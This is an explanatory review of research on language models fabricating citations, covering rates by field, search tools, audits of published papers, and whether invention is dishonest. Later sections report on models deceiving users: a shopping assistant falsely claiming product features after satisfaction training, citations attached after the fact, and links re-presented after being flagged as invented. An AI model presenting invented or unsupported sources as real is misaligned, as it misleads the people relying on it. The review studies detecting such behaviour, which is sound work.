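*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) found similar variation in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and diseases. Seifi and Seyfi asked three models for ten references on each of ten topics, with search turned off. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. For the three models combined, the rate ranged from 7% on managing blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage to 50% on monitoring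 the brain with several instruments at once. Grok-4 fabricated nine of its ten references on brain monitoring, but none on raised pressure inside the skull.

The real works that models cite also tend to be widely cited. In Naser's study, the median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a larger study in which GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers in many disciplines. Only 40% to 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field. This fits the idea that a citation must appear often in training data before a model can reproduce it, although a person asked for references would also tend to name well-known work.

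Fabrication rates also vary by type of work. In Walters and Wilder's test, GPT-4 fabricated 8% of the books it cited, 18% of the articles, and 70% of the book chapters (though there were only 23 chapters). *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025) found a larger gap between articles and books, with 78% of journal articles fabricated and 12.9% of books. DeepSeek fabricated nothing in that test. Microsoft's Copilot gave essentially the same ten references in all five areas of knowledge, keeping the authors and years and changing only the titles and source names.

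This may help explain why the humanities, where scholars often cite books, do not clearly have a higher fabrication rate. The evidence is thin and mostly comes from older models. In a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues, summarised by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote five literature reviews in the humanities and five in the natural sciences. It fabricated 23.4% of the references in the humanities and 27.3% in the natural sciences, rates too close to distinguish. However, 89.4% of the DOIs in the humanities were false, compared with 61.8% in the natural sciences. Checking only the DOIs would therefore have suggested a large gap between the two fields, although similar shares of the cited works existed.

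In economics, Buchanan and colleagues found that over 30% of GPT-3.5's citations did not exist, according to Naser's summary. The model became less reliable as prompts became more specialised.

### Law

The most widely quoted figures for law come from Dahl and colleagues (2024), who reported hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Meta's Llama 2. As *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes, these rates came from questions about federal court cases. They do not measure fabricated citations, because a model could get such a question wrong by misstating what a court decided in a real case.

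*Who Checks the Citations?* measures invented citations more directly. The researchers had eight ChatGPT models draft legal documents from 92 prompts modelled on filings in which courts had found fabrications. They then looked up more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. The fabrication rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates include citations in which the case name does not match the volume and page number, so the share of citations to cases that do not exist may be lower.

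Except for GPT-3.5's, these rates are far below most rates for scientific papers. One likely reason is that a model drafting a legal document can choose to cite cases that appear often in its training data. But GPT-3.5 fabricated about a quarter of its references even though it cited mostly landmark cases, with a median of over 500 citations. GPT-4o cited less famous cases and fabricated far fewer references.

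*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that models hallucinated 66.9% of the precedents they mentioned, compared with 14.8% of the statutes, when answering the same exam questions. We would expect this difference if the training text repeats the main statutes constantly and mentions most individual decisions rarely. A single rate for "law" would therefore depend heavily on whether the task called for statutes or cases.

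### Recent papers and strict instructions

Recent papers, like obscure ones, are harder for models to cite because few people have discussed or cited them yet. A model cannot recall papers that appeared after its training data ended. In Naser's test, every model did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for recent advances than when asked for important papers.

In *GhostCite*, the fabrication rate rose from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. This is partly because the researchers grouped references by the publication year the model gave, which the model makes up when it fabricates a reference. A model that has seen no papers from 2025 could have a rate of nearly 100% for that year by putting recent dates on invented papers.

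*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* tests the effect of dates more directly, by changing the instructions but not the questions. Each of four models answered 144 questions under five kinds of prompt. The first asked for a paragraph with exactly five references. The second added a publication date range, typically five years long and always ending in 2025. The third asked for a survey of the topic with eight references, and the fourth told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents. The fifth combined all three changes. The table shows the percentage of references labelled existing, followed by the percentage labelled fabricated. The rest were unresolved.

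| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 38.1 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 28.1 | 6.8 / 36.9 | 9.0 / 44.2 |
| Range of years | 11.9 / 34.7 | 1.9 / 45.1 | 1.1 / 39.4 | 1.4 / 45.5 |
| Survey | 47.5 / 16.1 | 20.3 / 30.2 | 3.8 / 43.6 | 2.0 / 54.7 |
| No claimed access | 34.9 / 16.5 | 17.5 / 31.7 | 4.5 / 39.8 | 7.8 / 41.0 |
| All three | 10.6 / 35.9 | 0.5 / 45.2 | 0.8 / 38.6 | 0.1 / 50.7 |

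Of the three individual changes, specifying a range of years reduced real references by far the most for Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o. The two smaller models produced few real references to begin with. Even so, at most 2.7% of the references had dates outside the range. A model can follow this instruction by writing a suitable year, whether or not it knows a paper from that year. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so it could not have known any papers from the end of the range.

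When asked for a survey, Claude Sonnet gave a higher share of real references, perhaps because a broad request lets it cite well-known papers, but Qwen's fabrication rate rose by ten percentage points. The number of references requested may matter less than their subject. *GhostCite* asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time and found no consistent effect across models.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, tested strict citation requirements by having four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without strict requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims instead of fabricating citations. The sample is small, but the second finding matters for using references to measure honesty,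 because a looser prompt could lower the fabrication rate while leaving just as much unfounded material in the text, where a database search would not catch it.

Telling a model not to fabricate references is not enough to prevent it. Seifi and Seyfi explicitly prohibited fabrication in their prompt, and 28.3% of the references were still fabricated. But they also required exactly ten references per topic, all from 2020 or later. They did not test the prompt without this prohibition, so we can't tell whether it helped.

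### Fabricated references in published papers

Several groups have searched the published literature for fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in four archives and estimated that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared there in 2025. Their data ended in August, so the estimate assumes that the trend continued for the rest of the year.

By August 2025, the estimated rate was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical articles), and 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science). It was much higher, at 1.91%, on SSRN (working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities).

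An audit by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, published in *The Lancet*, found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

These two audits' rates for biomedicine differ widely. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, gives the *Lancet* audit's rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The biomedical papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% would mean nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, more than 25 times the *Lancet* audit's figure.

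Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. According to Badalova and Mayr, the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed identifier, about 97 million out of 126 million, so it would have missed any fabricated reference without one. Zhao and colleagues looked for missing titles whether or not the reference had an identifier, but their estimate depends on the assumption that ordinary errors stayed at their earlier level.

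Fabricated references have also appeared in papers at leading computer science conferences. *GhostCite* examined 56,381 papers on AI and computer security and found, after manual checks, that 604 (1.07%) contained an invalid citation. The share was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% from 2020 to 2024. Not all of these citations came from language models, since the count includes citations with badly garbled titles and papers published before ChatGPT existed. *HalluCitation Matters* covers 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Tay reports that nearly 300 of those papers contained at least one hallucinated citation, almost all of them from 2025.

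For law, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The list includes only cases that somebody noticed, and there is no figure for how many filings used AI, so we can't calculate a rate from it.

Even a perfect audit of published work would not reveal how often any model fabricates. The share of published references that are fabricated is roughly the product of three quantities: the share of references that came from models, the models' fabrication rate, and the share of fabrications that authors fail to remove. A published rate of about 0.27% could arise if 1% of references came from models that fabricate 27% of the time, and authors removed none of the fabrications. It could also arise if 10% came from models that fabricate 55% of the time, and authors removed 95% of the fabrications. Nobody knows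 the first or third quantity, and authors seldom record which model they used.

Both quantities probably vary a lot. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated references in fields where abstracts showed stronger signs of AI-assisted writing. They also found more in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications, who may be less able to recognise a reference that doesn't exist. In the *GhostCite* survey, 41.5% of authors admitted copying bibliographic entries without checking them.

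The rate of fabricated references in a field's published papers can be a misleading guide to how often models fabricate them in that field. Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates in computer science than in most other fields, and suggest heavy use of language models as a reason. But when Naser tested models directly, they did best on language processing and AI.

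## What does the rate show when a model can search?

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, but most of the rates in the previous section come from models working from memory. A model that searches can copy a reference from the results instead of recalling it, so a low fabrication rate may show only that the search tool works well.

### How search changes the task

In the usual method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the year of a court decision. With retrieval, the case's record is in the prompt, so the model only has to copy the year.

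In some systems, the model picks from a numbered list of retrieved documents and a program fills in the reference details. The model then can't cite a nonexistent work unless the collection contains one. Its fabrication rate will be zero even if it invents references freely when it works without search. In other systems, the model writes the references itself, so it can still miscopy a search result or add a reference from memory.

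In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider measured how much the tools matter by testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three set-ups. The model had to identify 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and produce a full reference for each. In the first set-up, it could only search the web. In the second, it searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and wrote the reference itself. In the third, it chose a DBLP record, and a program copied that record directly into a file. The table gives averages over three runs.

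| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the reference | DBLP, program copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Different paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search, the model changed an author's name from "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers when it had no real ones. These errors disappeared when the same model used DBLP instead, and the share of fully correct references almost tripled. The share of references to the wrong paper barely changed, probably because some descriptions fitted several papers.

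### Web addresses that never existed

Search does not always prevent fabrication. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked the web addresses that AI systems gave as sources in their answers to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The systems were eight models with search and two deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report.

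The researchers' program requested each address and counted it as dead if the server returned an error or did not respond. It then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The researchers called a dead address stale if the archive had a copy, since the page must once have existed, and hallucinated if it had none.

| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead and never archived |
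|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
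| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The share of addresses with no record of ever having existed therefore ranged from 3% to 13%. The paper reports 53,090 addresses for DRBench, but these ten systems account for only 23,269, probably because the total includes systems that the researchers excluded. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

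In the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 4.8% with ordinary search and 13.3% as a research agent, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the system around the model. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend parts of several retrieved addresses into a new one as it combines its sources. They also report that research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search.

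None of the roughly 110 dead addresses from four OpenAI models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote addresses without relying on their search results. Another possible explanation is that a search tool added a tracking code to the end of each address, while the archive held the page only under the plain address. For the Claude models and OpenAI's agent, more than half of the dead addresses had once worked, as we would expect if a search engine sometimes returned outdated results.

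### What the address check can miss

The address check counts invented links, which are not quite the same as fabricated references. If a model names a real article but gives a false link to it, the check counts the link, although the mistake is a metadata error. The check does not count a working link to a page that has nothing to do with the title.

The archive is also incomplete, so the check counts a real address as invented if its page has since disappeared and the archive never copied it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but they still describe their rates as lower bounds because they excluded addresses that returned a "forbidden" error, which many publishers send to automated visitors. When they opened a sample of 383 such addresses in a real browser, they classified 99.7% as not dead. But 84% were still blocked, which showed only that the website was running, and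 a publisher's site might block an invented address in the same way. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one.

The researchers also collected 168,021 addresses from three models with search on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Of these addresses, 8.2% were dead. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, it was 5.4% in business and 11.4% in theology. The paper does not separate these dead addresses into stale and invented ones, so the 3% to 13% range doesn't cover them.

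These addresses came from the data that each company's search tool returned, not from the text of the answers. The ExpertQA rates may therefore reflect the search tools more than the models' choices about what to cite. GPT-5.1's rate also depends heavily on how Reddit links are counted. About 18% of its addresses led to Reddit, which blocks bulk checks. The researchers counted them as working after opening some individually. If they had counted them all as dead, GPT-5.1's rate would have been 26.7%.

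### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned their check into a tool called urlhealth, which a model can use while it writes. The tool labels an address as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown, and the model can then replace the bad ones and check again. They report that, in a test on 435 ExpertQA questions, the share of dead addresses, including invented ones, fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

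The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A table in the same paper lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses after correction as likely hallucinated and another 0.6% as dead. Those figures imply that its rate fell about sevenfold, not 26-fold as the paper's text states. The tool also labelled 10% to 20% of each model's addresses "unknown". When the researchers examined 600 unknown addresses from the original answers, 11% were dead. If that share also held after correction, another 1% to 2% of all addresses would be dead.

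A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool badly. It repeatedly proposed links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its links still didn't work after as many as 14 rounds of checking.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Even if every reference exists, the answer may misrepresent what the sources contain. Magesh and colleagues found many such errors in legal research tools. Between March and May 2024, they tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, on 202 legal questions. All three searched legal databases before answering. The study found that these tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

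That figure is the rate of hallucinated answers, not of fabricated references. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support the claim, so an answer could count even if every case it cited was real. They don't report how many answers contained invented cases, but none of the 20 errors they describe in detail involves an invented case. The closest is a nonexistent paragraph that Westlaw's tool attributed to the real Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure.

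Most of the examples are misreadings. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court decision *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as still valid and cited the case that had overturned it. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinated answers, and poor search results contributed to 47% of those from Lexis+ AI.

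LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that this could be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet that standard. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it attributed a real case by another judge to him. Because the case exists, searching for it in a database would not reveal the error.

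The choice of denominator also affects the comparison between products. Ask Practical Law AI had one of the lower hallucination rates, but 62% of its answers were incomplete, meaning they gave no useful answer or no citation for their main claims. Nearly half of the remaining answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. The Westlaw tool's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, so each had more chances to contain an error.

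These rates are now old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recommends caution because the study appears to have tested earlier versions of the products. The study's distinction between whether a source is real and whether it supports the claim still applies.

### Measuring existence and support together

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured both properties in the same answers. They had GPT-4 write 1,200 medical questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's website, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum. They asked five systems the questions, including GPT-4 with and without web search. Their program, SourceCheckup, tested whether each link worked, split each answer into statements, and compared every statement with every source in the answer.

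| Measure | GPT-4 without search | GPT-4 with search |
|---|---|---|
| Links that worked | 69.2% | 99.2% |
| Statements with support | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| Answers with every statement supported | 22.7% | 54.3% |

Search almost eliminated broken links, but about 30% of statements were still not supported by any source in the answer. This test was lenient, because a statement passed even if the source that supported it was not the one the model had attached to it. However, part of the shortfall came from missing citations rather than misleading ones, since GPT-4 with search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers. If all of those answers failed, at least two-thirds of the answers with sources were fully supported.

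The results also depended heavily on the type of question. With search, GPT-4 fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to those based on Reddit posts. A single page could often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions were more open-ended and needed several sources.

Tests of research agents show a similar gap. Rao and colleagues cite DRBench results in which cited pages supported the claims 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. About 22% of the OpenAI agent's citations therefore failed to support its claims, while only 3.5% of its web addresses had no record of existing. They also cite DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity. The best agent scored only 65% for citation quality, one of the weakest parts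 of the agents' reports.

A source can support a claim that the model did not take from it. According to Rao and colleagues, Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in retrieval-based answers were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model wrote the claim from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. Such a citation may help a reader check the claim, but it gives a false impression of where the claim came from.

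### Why support is harder to check

A program can check whether a work exists using only its title or identifier. Checking whether the work supports a claim takes more effort, because someone has to isolate the claim, obtain the text of the source, find the relevant passage, and decide whether it says enough. Wu and colleagues checked more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, which was practical only because they automated the reading with GPT-4. Magesh and colleagues graded their legal answers by hand and describe the work as expensive and slow.

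The verdicts are also less certain than judgments of whether a reference exists. Human checkers agreed almost perfectly with Agrawal and colleagues' existence labels, but the three doctors who judged 284 pairs of statements and sources for Wu and colleagues agreed with one another only 85% of the time on average. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time. In the legal study, a second grader agreed with the original verdict on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

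Automatic checks of whether sources support a model's statements can still be useful. Doctors reviewed 110 of the statements that SourceCheckup had marked as unsupported in answers from GPT-4 with search, and agreed that 105 were unsupported. But the program has to be able to read the source. Rao and colleagues describe a test of miscitation detection in which accuracy was nearly perfect for open papers but only 66% to 80% for paywalled ones.

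Some disagreement would remain even with full access, because support is a matter of degree. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it relied on an overruled case, though they note that such a case could still help a lawyer begin their research. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, also considers whether a source suits the reader's purpose. A study of young adults may support a general statement about a drug but still be a poor basis for treating an elderly patient.

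### What each setting can measure

When a model works from memory, its fabrication rate reflects both how readily it invents references and how much of the literature it remembers. With search, the rate mainly measures the reliability of the whole system, including the search engine, the program that passes on its results and any checks on the final answer. The rate is then useful for choosing a product, but it is weak evidence about the model's honesty because engineers can lower it without changing the model.

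A model working from memory may have no internal signal that a reference is invented. But if it searches for a source and finds nothing, the failure is recorded in the text from which it generates its answer. If it then invents a source and presents it as real, ignorance is a much less convincing explanation.

The studies above give only limited evidence of how often this happens. In Szeider's web-search set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no paper for 30.1% of the descriptions and gave wrong details for 6.7%. It therefore seems to have left a gap more often than it filled one with false details, although wholly invented papers aren't a separate category. The made-up page numbers are a small example of invention after a failed search. When the same model wrote references from DBLP records, it often left out page numbers and other details, but it didn't make any up.

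GPT-5 nano's behaviour is more troubling, because it kept giving links after the tool had labelled them as likely hallucinated. Rao and colleagues attribute this to poor use of the tool, and a small model may lose track of which links have failed. Researchers could test this by asking the model afterwards which links the tool had flagged. If it listed them correctly but had still presented them as sources, confusion would be an unlikely explanation.

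In a direct test, researchers would ask a model for sources that do not exist, let it search, and record every search result. They would then count the references that match no existing work and that the model presents without a warning. They should not count a real work that the model remembers but the search missed, because no search tool covers everything.

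## Is a model that invents a reference being dishonest?

When a model writing from memory invents a reference, the text usually does not show whether the model had any sign that it had no source. The reference could be an honest mistake by a system that cannot tell memory from invention. It could reflect indifference, if the model can tell the difference but writes the same thing either way. Or it could be a false claim to have a source, made despite evidence that there is none.

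### Honest mistake, indifference or false claim

One argument that invented references are honest mistakes is that a model produces real and invented titles by the same process, and never looks up a record and finds it missing. People with certain memory disorders similarly fill gaps with detailed false memories that they sincerely report as true. An online discussion, *why is o1 so deceptive*, contains some informal evidence for this view. A commenter asked GPT-4o about a link that an OpenAI model had apparently made up, to a page on a real baking site. GPT-4o treated the link as genuine, so it didn't seem to be hiding anything.

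The case for indifference draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this account to language models. It also describes Hicks and colleagues' distinction between "soft" bullshit, which is only indifferent to the truth, and "hard" bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's aims.

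*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the strongest version of this argument. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, and the paper argues that these ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone but never truth, so models learn to please readers whether or not their statements are true. This seems overstated, because raters can notice errors, and some developers also train models to decline questions they can't answer.

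Liang and colleagues measure indifference by comparing a model's beliefs with its claims. For each statement, they estimate the model's belief from the probability it gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question. They then record whether the model claims in its answer that the statement is true (1) or false (0). Their Bullshit Index is:

index = 1 − |r|

Here *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to half of a set of statements and 0.1 to the other half. If it claims that the likely statements are true and the unlikely ones false, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims that half of each group is true, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would have an *r* of −1, which Liang and colleagues interpret as lying.

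In one test by Liang and colleagues, a model acted as a shopping assistant and sometimes had no information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of these cases before training that rewarded customer satisfaction, and in 84.5% afterwards. The researchers conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

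The index would be hard to apply to references. A model that answers every request presents every reference as real, so there are no denials to compare with and *r* is undefined. The index also couldn't distinguish indifference from knowingly passing off invented references as real. A model that lied in this way would present its genuine references as real too, so its claims would be the same whatever it believed.

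The argument that an invented reference is a false claim rests on the idea that citing a work implies it exists. Someone who asks for references wants real ones, and one participant in the discussion about o1 argues that the model would recognise this if asked. On this argument, a model makes a false claim if it has evidence that it is making up the details and presents the reference without a warning, even if it doesn't believe that the work is nonexistent.

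Both indifference and a false claim require the model to have some information about which of its references are real, because otherwise it has nothing to disregard or contradict. One could still call the output of a model without this information soft bullshit, but the label would describe how developers trained the model, and the output itself would be no different from an honest mistake.

### Asking models about their own references

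Agrawal and colleagues tested whether models can recognise their own inventions. They chose 200 computer science topics at random from a standard classification and asked six models for five existing references on each, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched for the titles on Bing and classed 46.8% of GPT-4's and 59.6% of ChatGPT's as invented. The rates for GPT-3 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 ranged from 66.2% to 76.7%.

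The researchers then asked each model directly, without giving it a search tool, whether the references for its own titles existed. They used three wordings. The first was a plain question, the second added that a language model had produced the reference, and the third also showed other references for comparison. The model answered each wording ten times, and the title's score was the share of "yes" answers.

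The researchers also asked indirectly, by having the model name a reference's authors in three separate sessions. The same model then compared the lists in pairs and estimated how much the names overlapped, and the average overlap was the score. They took this idea from detectives, who question witnesses separately and ask open-ended questions because made-up details are less likely to agree.

One of the titles was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked who wrote it, the model named Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein one time, and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai another time. The two lists have no names in common. But the model could still answer "yes" when the researchers asked directly whether the survey existed.

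The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separate real titles from invented ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

For GPT-4, the AUC was 0.887 for the plain direct question and 0.878 for the indirect one. The researchers also list scores for a random sample of 30 real and 30 invented titles. On the indirect question, 19 of the real titles scored 1 and 26 of the invented ones scored 0. The real title scored higher in 793 of the 900 possible pairs of a real and an invented title, and the two tied in 72. This gives an AUC of 0.92, slightly above the 0.878 for the full set.

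The method can pass invented titles and flag real ones. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three answers. They wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. For "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", also invented, two of the three answers named John Tukey, who wrote *Exploratory Data Analysis*. These answers agree because each title suggests an obvious author. Eight of 30 real titles from ChatGPT scored zero, so a model can produce a real title without being able to name its authors consistently. Direct questions tended to fail on invented titles that sounded plausible, such as a survey of a well-known topic.

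Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can, in a sense, "know" when it is hallucinating a reference. Their results support this for GPT-4 and, less strongly, for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither kind of question worked well for the smaller Llama models or GPT-3. The experiment dates from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated it on models released in 2025 or 2026. Newer models may recognise more of their fabricated references, but they may also invent titles that are harder to identify as fake.

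### References that recur across runs

More recently, Naser ran every prompt three times on models including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The pipeline matched a real work to 88.9% of the citations that a model gave in at least two runs, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared in only one.

Agreement between models was similarly informative. The pipeline matched 16.5% of titles given by only one model, 87.4% of those given by two, and 95.6% of those given by three or more. Naser's explanation is that a real work has a stable basis in the training text, while a model improvises an invented one each time.

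The true gap is probably smaller. If a model words a real title slightly differently in each run, the pipeline may treat the versions as separate citations and fail to match any of them. This would lower the figure for citations given once. The results may also include papers that models picked from a list of candidates, which would recur and are presumably real. Still, these errors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

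If a model names different authors each time it is asked for the same reference, its probabilities must be spread over many names at that point, whereas for a familiar citation one name is much more likely than the others. These probabilities therefore carry some information about whether the model is guessing as it writes, though the model may not use it. Once the program has picked a name, the text doesn't show how likely the alternatives were.

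### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied mainly two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using sparse autoencoders. These break a model's activity into features that often each respond to one kind of thing. The researchers found some features that were active almost only for names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for names it couldn't. One of the second kind responded to "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who does not exist, but not to LeBron James.

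They then strengthened the unfamiliar-name feature, which made the smaller Gemma chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a well-known player. The model normally refused a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the familiar-name feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

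These experiments show that the signal can be measured and also affects whether a model answers. But the questions already contained the names. A model that invents a reference produces the names itself, often combining the surnames of real researchers with a real journal. Each part might therefore register as familiar even though the combination is false.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model generated them. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a basic probe had an AUC of 0.87 and one that also adjusted the model had 0.90, compared with about 0.71 for measures based on the model's uncertainty. The better probe caught only 72% of invented details at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of real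 ones.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* reports results from probes trained separately on each field of the references that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had written. The probes had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on their own fields, but were close to chance on other fields, with AUCs from 0.46 to 0.59. This counts against the idea that the model has one general signal that a reference is invented. It may instead have separate, partial signals that a title, an author list or a year is wrong.

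The researchers also identified small groups of neurons linked to errors in each field and changed their activity. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%, while switching them off instead raised it to 82.8%. The improvement is only suggestive, because each condition involved about 100 references and the difference is about six or seven titles. The large fall shows that amplifying these neurons can disrupt recall, but many other kinds of interference could do the same.

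Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, grouped models' internal states by similarity and saw no obvious separation between hallucinated and other answers. This is weak evidence against a separation, because they tested small, old models and relied on labels from GPT-4.1, which was right only 75.2% of the time on a separate benchmark. Grouping states by similarity can also miss a signal that a trained probe would find.

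### Does the model use these signals when it writes?

A successful probe shows that an analyst can predict which references are invented, which could be possible even if the model has no knowledge of its own inventions. Naser's text classifier, for instance, had an AUC of 0.876 against the pipeline's labels without access to any model's internal activity. That is close to the internal probes' scores, although the tests and labels differ. An internal probe might likewise detect that a reference looks generic rather than whether the model remembers it.

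Obeso and colleagues' results raise the same doubt. A probe trained on one model could also detect inventions in another model's text, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on the first model's own text. They conclude that the probes mostly capture general signs of factuality. The model reading the text may contain information that a detail is wrong, or the detail may look wrong, but neither shows what information was available to the model that wrote it.

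The timing of these tests also matters, because recognising a false title is easier than foreseeing that the next few words will make it false. Agrawal and colleagues asked their questions after the title was complete, and *Where Fake Citations Are Made* applied its probes to finished references fed back into the model. People often notice their own mistakes on rereading, which doesn't mean they were lying when they made them.

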